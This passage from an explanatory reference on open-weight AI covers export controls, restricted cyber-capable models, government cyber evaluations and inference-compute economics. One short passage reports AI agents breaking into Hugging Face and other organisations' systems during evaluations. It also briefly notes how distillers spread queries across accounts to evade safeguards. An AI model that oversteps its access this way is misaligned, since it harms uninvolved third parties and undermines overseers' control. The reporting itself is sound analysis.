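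The draft may also have discouraged some releases before becoming law. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen without weights, that Tencent had reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Owners can therefore lose access to a capability even while new weights keep appearing, because a developer can weaken the model before publishing it.

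Other companies might do the opposite and publish large models early. The draft exempts weights that are already public, so, as ChinaTalk points out, developers have a reason to release models above the thresholds before the final rules arrive. A burst of new Chinese weights this winter wouldn't necessarily mean that the supply was secure.

### Developers can stop publishing

Alibaba may have withheld its flagship model for commercial reasons. Open weights helped Chinese companies win users and trust while they were catching up with American developers, but ChinaTalk notes that the companies gave up revenue. Once a company has a well-known model that customers would pay for, it gains less from giving the weights away. Open-weight developers may therefore become more likely to close their models as they approach the frontier.

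The American company Meta has also changed its mind about publishing weights. It published those of its Llama models, withheld those of Muse Spark, and later published those of Muse Glimmer. No government forced Meta to withhold Muse Spark's weights, and people who already had Llama's weights had no say in whether Meta would release a successor.

Developers of closed models also have some influence over the supply of open ones, because an open model's developer may rely on distillation from a stronger closed model. Distillation can save much of the work of finding good solutions to hard problems, but it can't begin until the closed model is available.

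It is hard to tell how much the best open models depend on distillation. Chinese developers could trail by four months because they wait for each American release and learn from it, or because they do their own research with fewer chips. Distillation could explain Kimi K3's weaker results on less familiar tests, but so could other causes.

Closed developers resist distillation with technical barriers, such as Fable 5's classifiers, and with contracts, such as OpenAI's agreement with SpaceX. Neither can stop distillation completely, because someone copying a model can spread queries across many accounts and make them look like ordinary work. Stricter measures would also block more innocent customers. But if open models depend heavily on distillation, even partial success would slow their progress while their developers remained free to publish weights.

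### American policy on weights and chips

The United States briefly had its own plan to control the export of weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered certain closed models as well as advanced chips, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The rule used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It was meant to keep closed weights away from America's adversaries, whereas the Chinese draft also applies to weights that developers want to release publicly. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

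It formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, but at the same time tightened controls on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China more than 12 million units of computing capacity, measured as "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one.

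A cluster of 760 chips is plenty for running or fine-tuning models, but too small for a frontier training run. The example run at the start of this reference, with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, would take one and a half to three and a half years on it. Chinese companies can still train on chips inside China, and the US government may grant some licences. But the new rule makes it harder for them to add capacity abroad, at a time when China's draft offers automatic licences to companies that build their own computing centres there.

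The Chinese and American governments both influence whether new Chinese weights appear. China can refuse permission to publish a model, and the United States can make it harder to train one. Requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models would instead reduce demand, but it wouldn't stop users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Brazil, from downloading the next Kimi model.

A supply of good open models from other countries would make owners of inference hardware less dependent on either decision. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which Mistral AI, Perplexity, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab pool research, data and computing resources to develop open frontier models. Organisations that run their own models need chips, so Nvidia has a more lasting commercial reason to support open weights than developers that earn their money by selling access to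 models. But the coalition's members would still decide what to publish, and hardware owners cannot make them keep publishing.

### A year without new weights

In May the best open models trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI puts the frontier's recent rise at about 14 points a year. If open releases stopped completely and closed ones continued at that rate, the gap after t years would be:

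gap = 8 + 14t

It would be 15 points after six months and 22 after a year. Twenty-two points is nearly three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and equals about 19 months of progress at the assumed rate.

The gap between open models and the closed frontier would grow more slowly if the frontier slowed down, reaching only 15 points after a year if the frontier advanced by 7 points a year, for example. Another supplier of open weights would also limit the damage, even if hardly anyone chooses its models today. Suppose the best non-Chinese open models were 6 points behind the Chinese ones and kept pace with the closed frontier. If Chinese releases stopped, then without that slowdown the gap would widen from 8 to 14 points over about five months and stay there, because the non-Chinese models would by then have caught up with the last Chinese releases.

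The formula measures the owner's position relative to the frontier. The frozen model itself doesn't get worse, so whether the gap matters depends on the work:

- **Fixed tasks.** A hospital that uses a model to summarise letters can expect the same quality next year. Translating old documents, sorting complaints and checking notes for broken links are similar. The owner misses out on improvements but keeps a working tool.
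- **Tasks that need recent knowledge.** A frozen model knows nothing about laws, products or events that came after its training. The owner can often add current documents to the prompt. This works well for a new price list, but less well for a programming language that has changed in hundreds of small ways.
- **Competitive tasks.** A software company with a frozen model may lose customers to rivals with better ones, even if its own work is as good as before. A negotiator or financial trader would have a similar problem.
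- **Defence against attackers.** A security team needs to find weaknesses before attackers do. If the attackers use newer models, a defensive tool that worked well two years ago may miss what they find.

Attackers can keep old weights too. Ding and Anderson mention CrowdStrike research that found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. China's controls couldn't remove that model from the hackers' machines or from a hospital's.

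Weights that are already released stay available, which limits how much coercive leverage China would gain by stopping new releases. A company that can't get the next Qwen can keep using the current one and has months to find another supplier, whereas a factory that can't get Chinese magnets may have to stop production when its stock runs out. The threat would be most serious for organisations that are in competitive fields and can't or don't want to use American models.

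Open publication is also a poor way to reward friends and punish opponents, because anyone can download the same file. To be selective, China would have to stop publishing the weights and license them privately to chosen governments or companies. The draft could support such a system. The ministry has promised to ease exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China supports. But every licensee would hold a copy, and if one leaked it, everyone else could run the model too.

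## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: capabilities kept from the public

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each trained a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that they let only selected organisations use it for that work. Everyone else had to defend their computers with something weaker. Buying more inference hardware didn't help, because the weights stayed with the developers and their cloud partners.

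### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software.

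Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about eight times what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3. Partners agreed to share their findings with each other where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because, in a few weeks of use, the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws the software's developers didn't know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted to fix as many flaws as possible before less careful people could look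 for them. It also wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In June it suspended the successor model, Mythos 5, for two weeks under the US export order. On 6 October it began letting security professionals apply for three levels of access, though it still decides who qualifies. It said Glasswing's members would move to one of these levels.

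### Astra's restricted functions

OpenAI planned to sell its model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public with the strongest cyber functions blocked. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company warned that it couldn't rule out "critical" abilities under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

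- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into exploits. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI tested it on 20 newer ones. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in that test. It also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

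The security company Irregular was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently.

OpenAI gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers first and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would also block some legitimate defensive work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has both a commercial and a safety interest in who gets the full version.

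### Why a stronger attacker matters to an owner

Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server to look for flaws in its software. The strongest model could find ten flaws, but the hospital's model finds only eight. After the hospital fixes those eight, an attacker with the strongest model needs only one of the other two to get in, so even a small difference in ability between the models can leave the hospital vulnerable.

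The attacker still has to get hold of the stronger model. A criminal could try to get past the public version's safeguards, steal an approved customer's login, or wait for an open-weight model of the same quality. A government might have a comparable model of its own. Most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*. Developers of closed models can detect and ban criminals, as OpenAI did in July with a Cambodian scam network that used ChatGPT, but nobody can do that to a criminal who runs downloaded weights.

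Restricted models also help people who can't use them. When a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in Linux and the maintainers fix it, every hospital that runs Linux can install the fix. Hospitals have to do so quickly, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. A hospital gets no such help with software that no one else uses.

For that software, the hospital may prefer an open-weight model, which is less likely to refuse and can be very cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, the hospital could afford to check its code far more often with DeepSeek.

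### What a few months are worth

AISI measures hacking ability partly with *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* with those from a joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Each model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

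| Model | Who could use it | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone with the hardware | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's customers | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone with the hardware | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Selected organisations | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Selected organisations | Not given | 6 of 10 |
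| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's customers, with safeguards | Not given | 3 of 10 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview about two months later. In that time, the best result went from getting halfway through the attack on average to sometimes taking over the whole network. A defender who tested the network with a model two months behind could have seen every attack fail and wrongly concluded that the network was safe from the best models.

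Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If a model has the same probability p of getting through each step, then:

probability of completing all 32 steps = p³²

If the model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole attack only about 3 times in 100. At 96.3 per cent per step it succeeds 30 times in 100, and at 98.4 per cent, 60 times. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these aren't estimates for Mythos Preview, but they show how a modest improvement per step can turn frequent failure into frequent success.

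The improvement from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 could be partly luck, though, because ten attempts is a small sample. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had nine successes between them, their totals would differ by three or more over a third of the time. The network was also an easy target, with no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

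AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from a gap of mostly six to ten months in 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months before it, but on simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks and did worse on *The Last Ones* than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it was released.

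AISI's estimates of the speed of progress help to show what such a lag costs. They use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In February AISI estimated that the frontier's time horizon in cybersecurity was doubling every 4.7 months. If open models follow the same path some months later, then:

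frontier's time horizon ÷ open model's time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a lag of four to seven months, the frontier model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If task length doubled every eight months, the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, the same lag would make them only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. The owner's disadvantage can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

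AISI's July estimate relied mainly on 70 short tasks, with few simulated networks to check them against. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The models that the open ones matched also came out before the big improvement in April, and AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would make the same improvement.

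The results for Kimi K3, released later in July, partly answer that question. K3 completed *The Last Ones* once, and its weights were public less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But it completed five fewer steps on average than Mythos Preview had in April, and the best American models were by then averaging 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but recorded no confirmed successes on its hardest set.

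Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and puts it six to seven months behind the leading closed models. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range.

### A harder test

AISI needed a harder test than *The Last Ones*, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company with separate office, management and research networks. Zero Energy has much stronger protections and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera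 la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* describes as OpenAI's July model, failed every time, so here too the gap between a model that failed and one that succeeded was about two months.

The successful attacks were cheap. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems AISI had meant to protect. Zero Energy had no security team, and AISI had disabled an important Windows defence. A company with good security staff might have caught the models, but AISI didn't test this.

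Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. If they trail by the four to seven months AISI gives, they would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, between March and June. But someone would have to publish the weights with their cyber abilities intact, and China's draft export rules may discourage that.

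Most of what Haigh advises doesn't require a frontier model. He wants organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, fix flaws within hours, keep tested backups and watch for intruders. A hospital that does these things is harder to harm, even for a much stronger attacker.

### Models used only inside their developer

Some models are available only to the company that trained them. OpenAI has published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model that it hasn't released. Mathematicians can check the proofs but can't use the model on their own problems. Anthropic likewise spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to search for flaws before most people knew the model existed.

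A model can also improve without a new release. The version of Mythos Preview that completed *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts had the same name as the earlier version. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave the newer version to its partners too, but the company could have kept it for its own staff, and outsiders wouldn't have known how much better it was.

Keeping a model in-house also delays anyone who wants to distil it, while its developer can use it for research, including on the next model.

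Models kept from the public may still affect people outside the company. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the open-weight models people download. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that four versions of Claude had also breached other organisations' systems. Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. But OpenAI runs that evaluation itself, and outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to disclose and on the early access they give to testers such as AISI.

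### Time for defenders

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Willison, who wasn't one of Anthropic's partners, thought the risks were credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

The 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's partners found are good evidence that defenders used the time, but Anthropic's total doesn't show how many fixes reached users. More direct evidence comes from the British government, which used frontier AI in two pilot schemes to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

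The restriction may have kept similar capabilities from the public for less time than Anthropic hoped. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, and it did as well as that model's first version on *The Last Ones*. Sceptics discussed in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted that the two models were also level on a range of other cyber benchmarks. However, GPT-5.5's safeguards may have stopped many attackers.

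AI-assisted attacks have continued. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent ones on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It doesn't name the models involved, so these cases can't show whether restricting Mythos and Astra made a difference.

### Power for developers

The case against restriction is that it gives a few companies the power to decide who can defend themselves well. Anthropic chose Glasswing's launch partners, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A small rival without access had to compete with companies that could use a much better tool. The US government also gained power, because its June order let it decide which organisations could resume using Mythos 5.

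Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has called dependence on foreign technology "a question of democratic power". He argues that if the British state can't control the technologies the country relies on, neither can its people. He was talking about AI in general, but restricted cyber models are a clear example, because a foreign company can deny them to a hospital or a government.

These facts show who holds the power, but not that Anthropic or OpenAI has abused it. Stronger evidence would be a company turning down a qualified applicant because it was a competitor, or using access to win concessions in an unrelated deal. Anthropic's move to open applications in October reduces the concern somewhat. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could choose the members more fairly but would still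 need Anthropic to supply the model.

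## FrontierMath Erdős: how results depend on the compute spent

Two people with the same model weights can get different results if one of them can use more compute on each task. With more compute, a model can reason for longer, check its work and start again when an approach fails. Researchers call this inference scaling. A developer therefore keeps an advantage over someone who downloads its weights, because it can run the same model on far more hardware.

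### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of them online. Of these, 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially important and difficult, and Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. A model has to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a computer can check it.

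Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models each attempted every problem once, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000.

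| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for large enough sets, the largest number can be smaller than any given fraction of 2ⁿ.

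The three extra solutions all cost more than $300, which suggests that the larger budgets helped. But some attempts also used a different agent setup, and some problems got more attempts than others. Repetition alone can make a big difference. If a model has a one in three chance of solving a problem, three attempts will solve it about 70 per cent of the time, even if none is longer than the first. Epoch AI gave the extra attempts only to Astra, so nobody knows whether Fable 5.1 would have solved anything with the same money.

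Epoch AI's official run accidentally compared two budgets. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the test software calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra solved problem 1 during this run for $405, but Epoch AI left that solution out of the official score. With the same setup, Astra thus solved two problems within a budget of $300 each and three within about $550 each. One extra problem is very weak evidence, and Astra might have paced itself differently if the software had shown its true budget.

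The number of solutions per dollar also fell as spending rose. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000 when each attempt costs $300. Across all attempts, the cost per solved problem was at least $44,000. Astra tried 56 of the other problems between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed.

By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from the unreleased OpenAI model behind that month's mass release of proofs. That model may have had better training, a far bigger inference budget, or both, and the number of solutions isn't enough to tell which.

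### The same models with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test at AISI that varied the token budget and kept everything else the same. The test covered six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model used the same agent software and made ten attempts at each task. The researchers recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first gave a correct answer, so they could work out from a single long attempt what the model would have scored with any smaller budget.

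| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, is the clearest case of extra compute adding almost nothing, even with a budget 600 times as large. The small gains on the two programming tests, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, are weaker evidence that extra compute adds little, because their usual budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems (with known answers, unlike the Erdős ones), and its margin of error, 11.0 points either way, is nearly as large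 as the gain.

The scoring was also somewhat lenient. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and a task usually counted as solved if any of them was right. In half of the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct. Someone working on a real problem often has no such feedback. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, the models solved fewer tasks on most of the benchmarks.

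Compute makes a bigger difference in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that frontier models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours, and that raising the budget to 50 million tokens extends this to tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI expects the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit.

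Newer models also make better use of extra compute. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the AISI test, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than their successors. The test didn't include open-weight models, but if they follow the same pattern, an owner of old weights can't match newer models just by running the old ones longer.

Models of similar age can respond very differently to a larger reasoning budget. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points when its budget was raised from low to high. GPT-5.4's scores stayed within a 3.7-point range across all three settings, and it beat Gemini at each one.

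### Who pays for a better answer

In February 2025 Ord based his argument about open weights on who pays for the compute. Two open models could give equally good answers, one because it had a huge training run and the other because it uses 100 times as much compute to answer each question after a smaller run. The second is much less useful to someone with a single graphics card, because its developer has passed most of the cost on to its users. If developers mostly improve their models by using more compute per answer, publishing the weights gives away less, and people who already have plenty of hardware benefit most.

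Ord also expected people who paid more to get better answers. He quoted Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coca-Cola as everyone else, and thought the same had been true of AI until then. By early 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version of its service that used the most inference.

He offered a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

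effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a company and a household run the same model, but the company spends 1,000 times as much compute on each task. Those three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute are equivalent to 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. The company therefore gets results as good as the household would get from a model trained with about 126 times as much compute.

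Training compute for leading models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the company's advantage equals 2.1 ÷ 0.7 = 3 years of growth. Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. If efficiency triples every year, effective training compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, and the advantage shrinks to about 1.8 years.

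The length of the advantage depends on how fast training compute and efficiency grow. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates of four- to fivefold a year for training compute and two- to sixfold for efficiency, which give an advantage of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

AISI's cybersecurity figures provide a rough check on the rule. The rule converts a 20-fold increase in tokens, from 2.5 million to 50 million, to 0.9 orders of magnitude, or about nine months at 15-fold growth a year. The tasks became seven times as long, which would take 13 months at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February. The rule is roughly right here, though cybersecurity is one of the fields where extra compute helps most.

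An ordinary owner would have to wait a long time to generate 1,000 times as many tokens. Hegghammer's two gaming cards generate about 30,000 tokens in ten minutes, so 1,000 times as many would take them a week and use about £29 of electricity. A data centre could make 1,000 separate attempts in ten minutes, but it couldn't speed up one long chain of reasoning nearly as much.

The same rule gives a more encouraging result for the capability lag. If open weights trail the frontier by four to seven months, an owner could make up the difference by using roughly 4 to 10 times as much compute on each task. An owner could do this for a few important jobs, but it works only if the closed model's customers don't also increase their compute.

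### Where the rule stops working

The figure of 0.7 falls within a wide range. Ord (2025), in the revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* published in October, says that ten times the inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training. His source is *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which compared several techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step. With 15-fold yearly growth, this range implies an advantage of 1.2 to 2.6 years, compared with 1.8 years at 0.7.

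Ord notes that performance also often levels off after a few orders of magnitude of extra compute, so a factor of 1,000 is already near the limit of where the rule applies. In his example, someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times its normal compute might waste most of it. Developers keep finding ways to delay the plateau, but this takes research, and an owner has to wait for somebody to publish the method.

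How much extra inference helps depends on the task. It helps most with work that takes people a long time or has answers that are easy to check. A hospital that uses a model to summarise letters would probably gain very little from a thousandfold increase in inference compute, so being unable to afford one would do it little harm.

In his revised paper, Ord is more moderate than in the original and expects inference scaling to reduce the benefits and risks of open weights only "somewhat". He also describes an exception, which is that someone who needs high performance on just a few tasks can steal weights and spend heavily on those tasks. A legitimate owner can do the same. A small laboratory with one hard problem could run its machine for a week, but a company that wants answers of that quality for every customer needs a data centre.

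### Are the gains getting more expensive?

Ord's argument matters most if progress depends on spending more on inference, and he has since argued more strongly that it does. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises his later essays, in which he argues that most recent gains in reasoning come from inference scaling and that the cost of using agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. One of his reasons is that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to make good use of longer answers, which add to the cost of every use.

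Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that larger tasks cost more no matter who does them. A week of a programmer's time costs more than an hour, but that doesn't mean programmers are becoming less efficient. On this view, inference scaling means spending more on a task relative to what a person would cost to do it.

Redwood Research found that, measured that way, costs haven't risen from one frontier model to the next at the task length each can complete half the time. When the group capped spending at a thirty-second of the human cost, or $2 for an hour's work by someone paid $64 an hour, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months.

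This means that most of the recent progress didn't require extravagant spending on each task, which is good news for people with small budgets. It doesn't refute Ord's basic point that someone who spends more can often get more, but it suggests that open weights keep more of their value than his original paper implied. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in a related reply that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. It also argues that the data on scaling up reinforcement learning are too thin for firm conclusions.

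### How many copies can run

Compute also limits how many tasks a model can do at once. A household can run one agent, or a few if it accepts slower answers. Anthropic reports running roughly 30,000 agents at once on a single internal platform. One agent at home would need about 82 years to run for as many hours as those agents run in a day.

The comparison doesn't measure the quality of the work. Some of the 30,000 agents may be waiting for a program to finish or repeating what another agent has done. But many kinds of work are easy to split among agents. For example, a company can search a thousand files for bugs at the same time, or try a hundred designs and keep the best one.

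Longer reasoning leaves fewer chips for running more copies of a model. The example cluster at the start of this reference could run about 150,000 conversations at once after it finished training. If each task needed 1,000 times as much compute, it could run only 150. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to reduce the immediate effect of a powerful new model, since even its developer couldn't run many copies at first.

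A developer can choose between better training and more copies, while an owner of inference hardware can only add copies. Epoch AI illustrates the choice with a model that uses 10²⁶ operations for training and the same amount for inference. Doubling the inference compute doubles the output, because twice as many copies can run. Doubling the training compute instead also doubles the output, because the better model needs less inference for each piece of work. If both hold, a developer that doubles both gets four times the output for twice the compute. This works only over a limited range, within which large developers gain more than their share of the world's chips would suggest.

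### Using inference to build the next model

The 30,000 agents matter more if they help train their successors. Inside a laboratory, agents can write the code for training runs, carry out and analyse small experiments, debug failing runs, and create and grade new training problems. A household's agents can do useful work too, but the household can't use what it learns to train a better frontier model.

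Copies alone don't guarantee fast progress, since some steps can't go faster. Suppose programming takes up 40 per cent of the time it takes to develop a model, and agents do it ten times as fast. The project then takes 60 + 4 = 64 per cent as long, so it moves about 1.6 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, the project would move only about 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the time might go on experiments that need scarce training chips, which would leave many agents waiting.

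Inference can also produce training material. Ord describes a method called iterated distillation and amplification, in which a developer gives a model a lot of compute so that it finds better answers than it normally would. The developer then trains a new model to give those answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search program used those suggestions to look many moves ahead. Together they played much better than the network alone. After each batch of 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. Within 72 hours the system won 100 games to nil against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated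 in the low 3,000s, so the final network played at a professional level without looking ahead.

In this example inference compute became a lasting improvement in the weights, which later users got without having to repeat the search. If the same method worked for language models, and the developer published the results, it would weaken Ord's case against open weights. But Go has a clear winner, unlike most work. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory succeed with the full cycle on language models, which he took as a reason for caution. Developers already train on answers that their models used a lot of inference compute to find. A laboratory with thousands of spare chips can produce far more of these answers than an owner with two gaming cards.

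### Who benefits from cheaper inference

Ord points out that inference scaling could help smaller players, partly because an organisation can spread inference over many sites and doesn't have to find a single huge supply of electricity. A hundred universities with one server each could run a hundred copies of Kimi K3.

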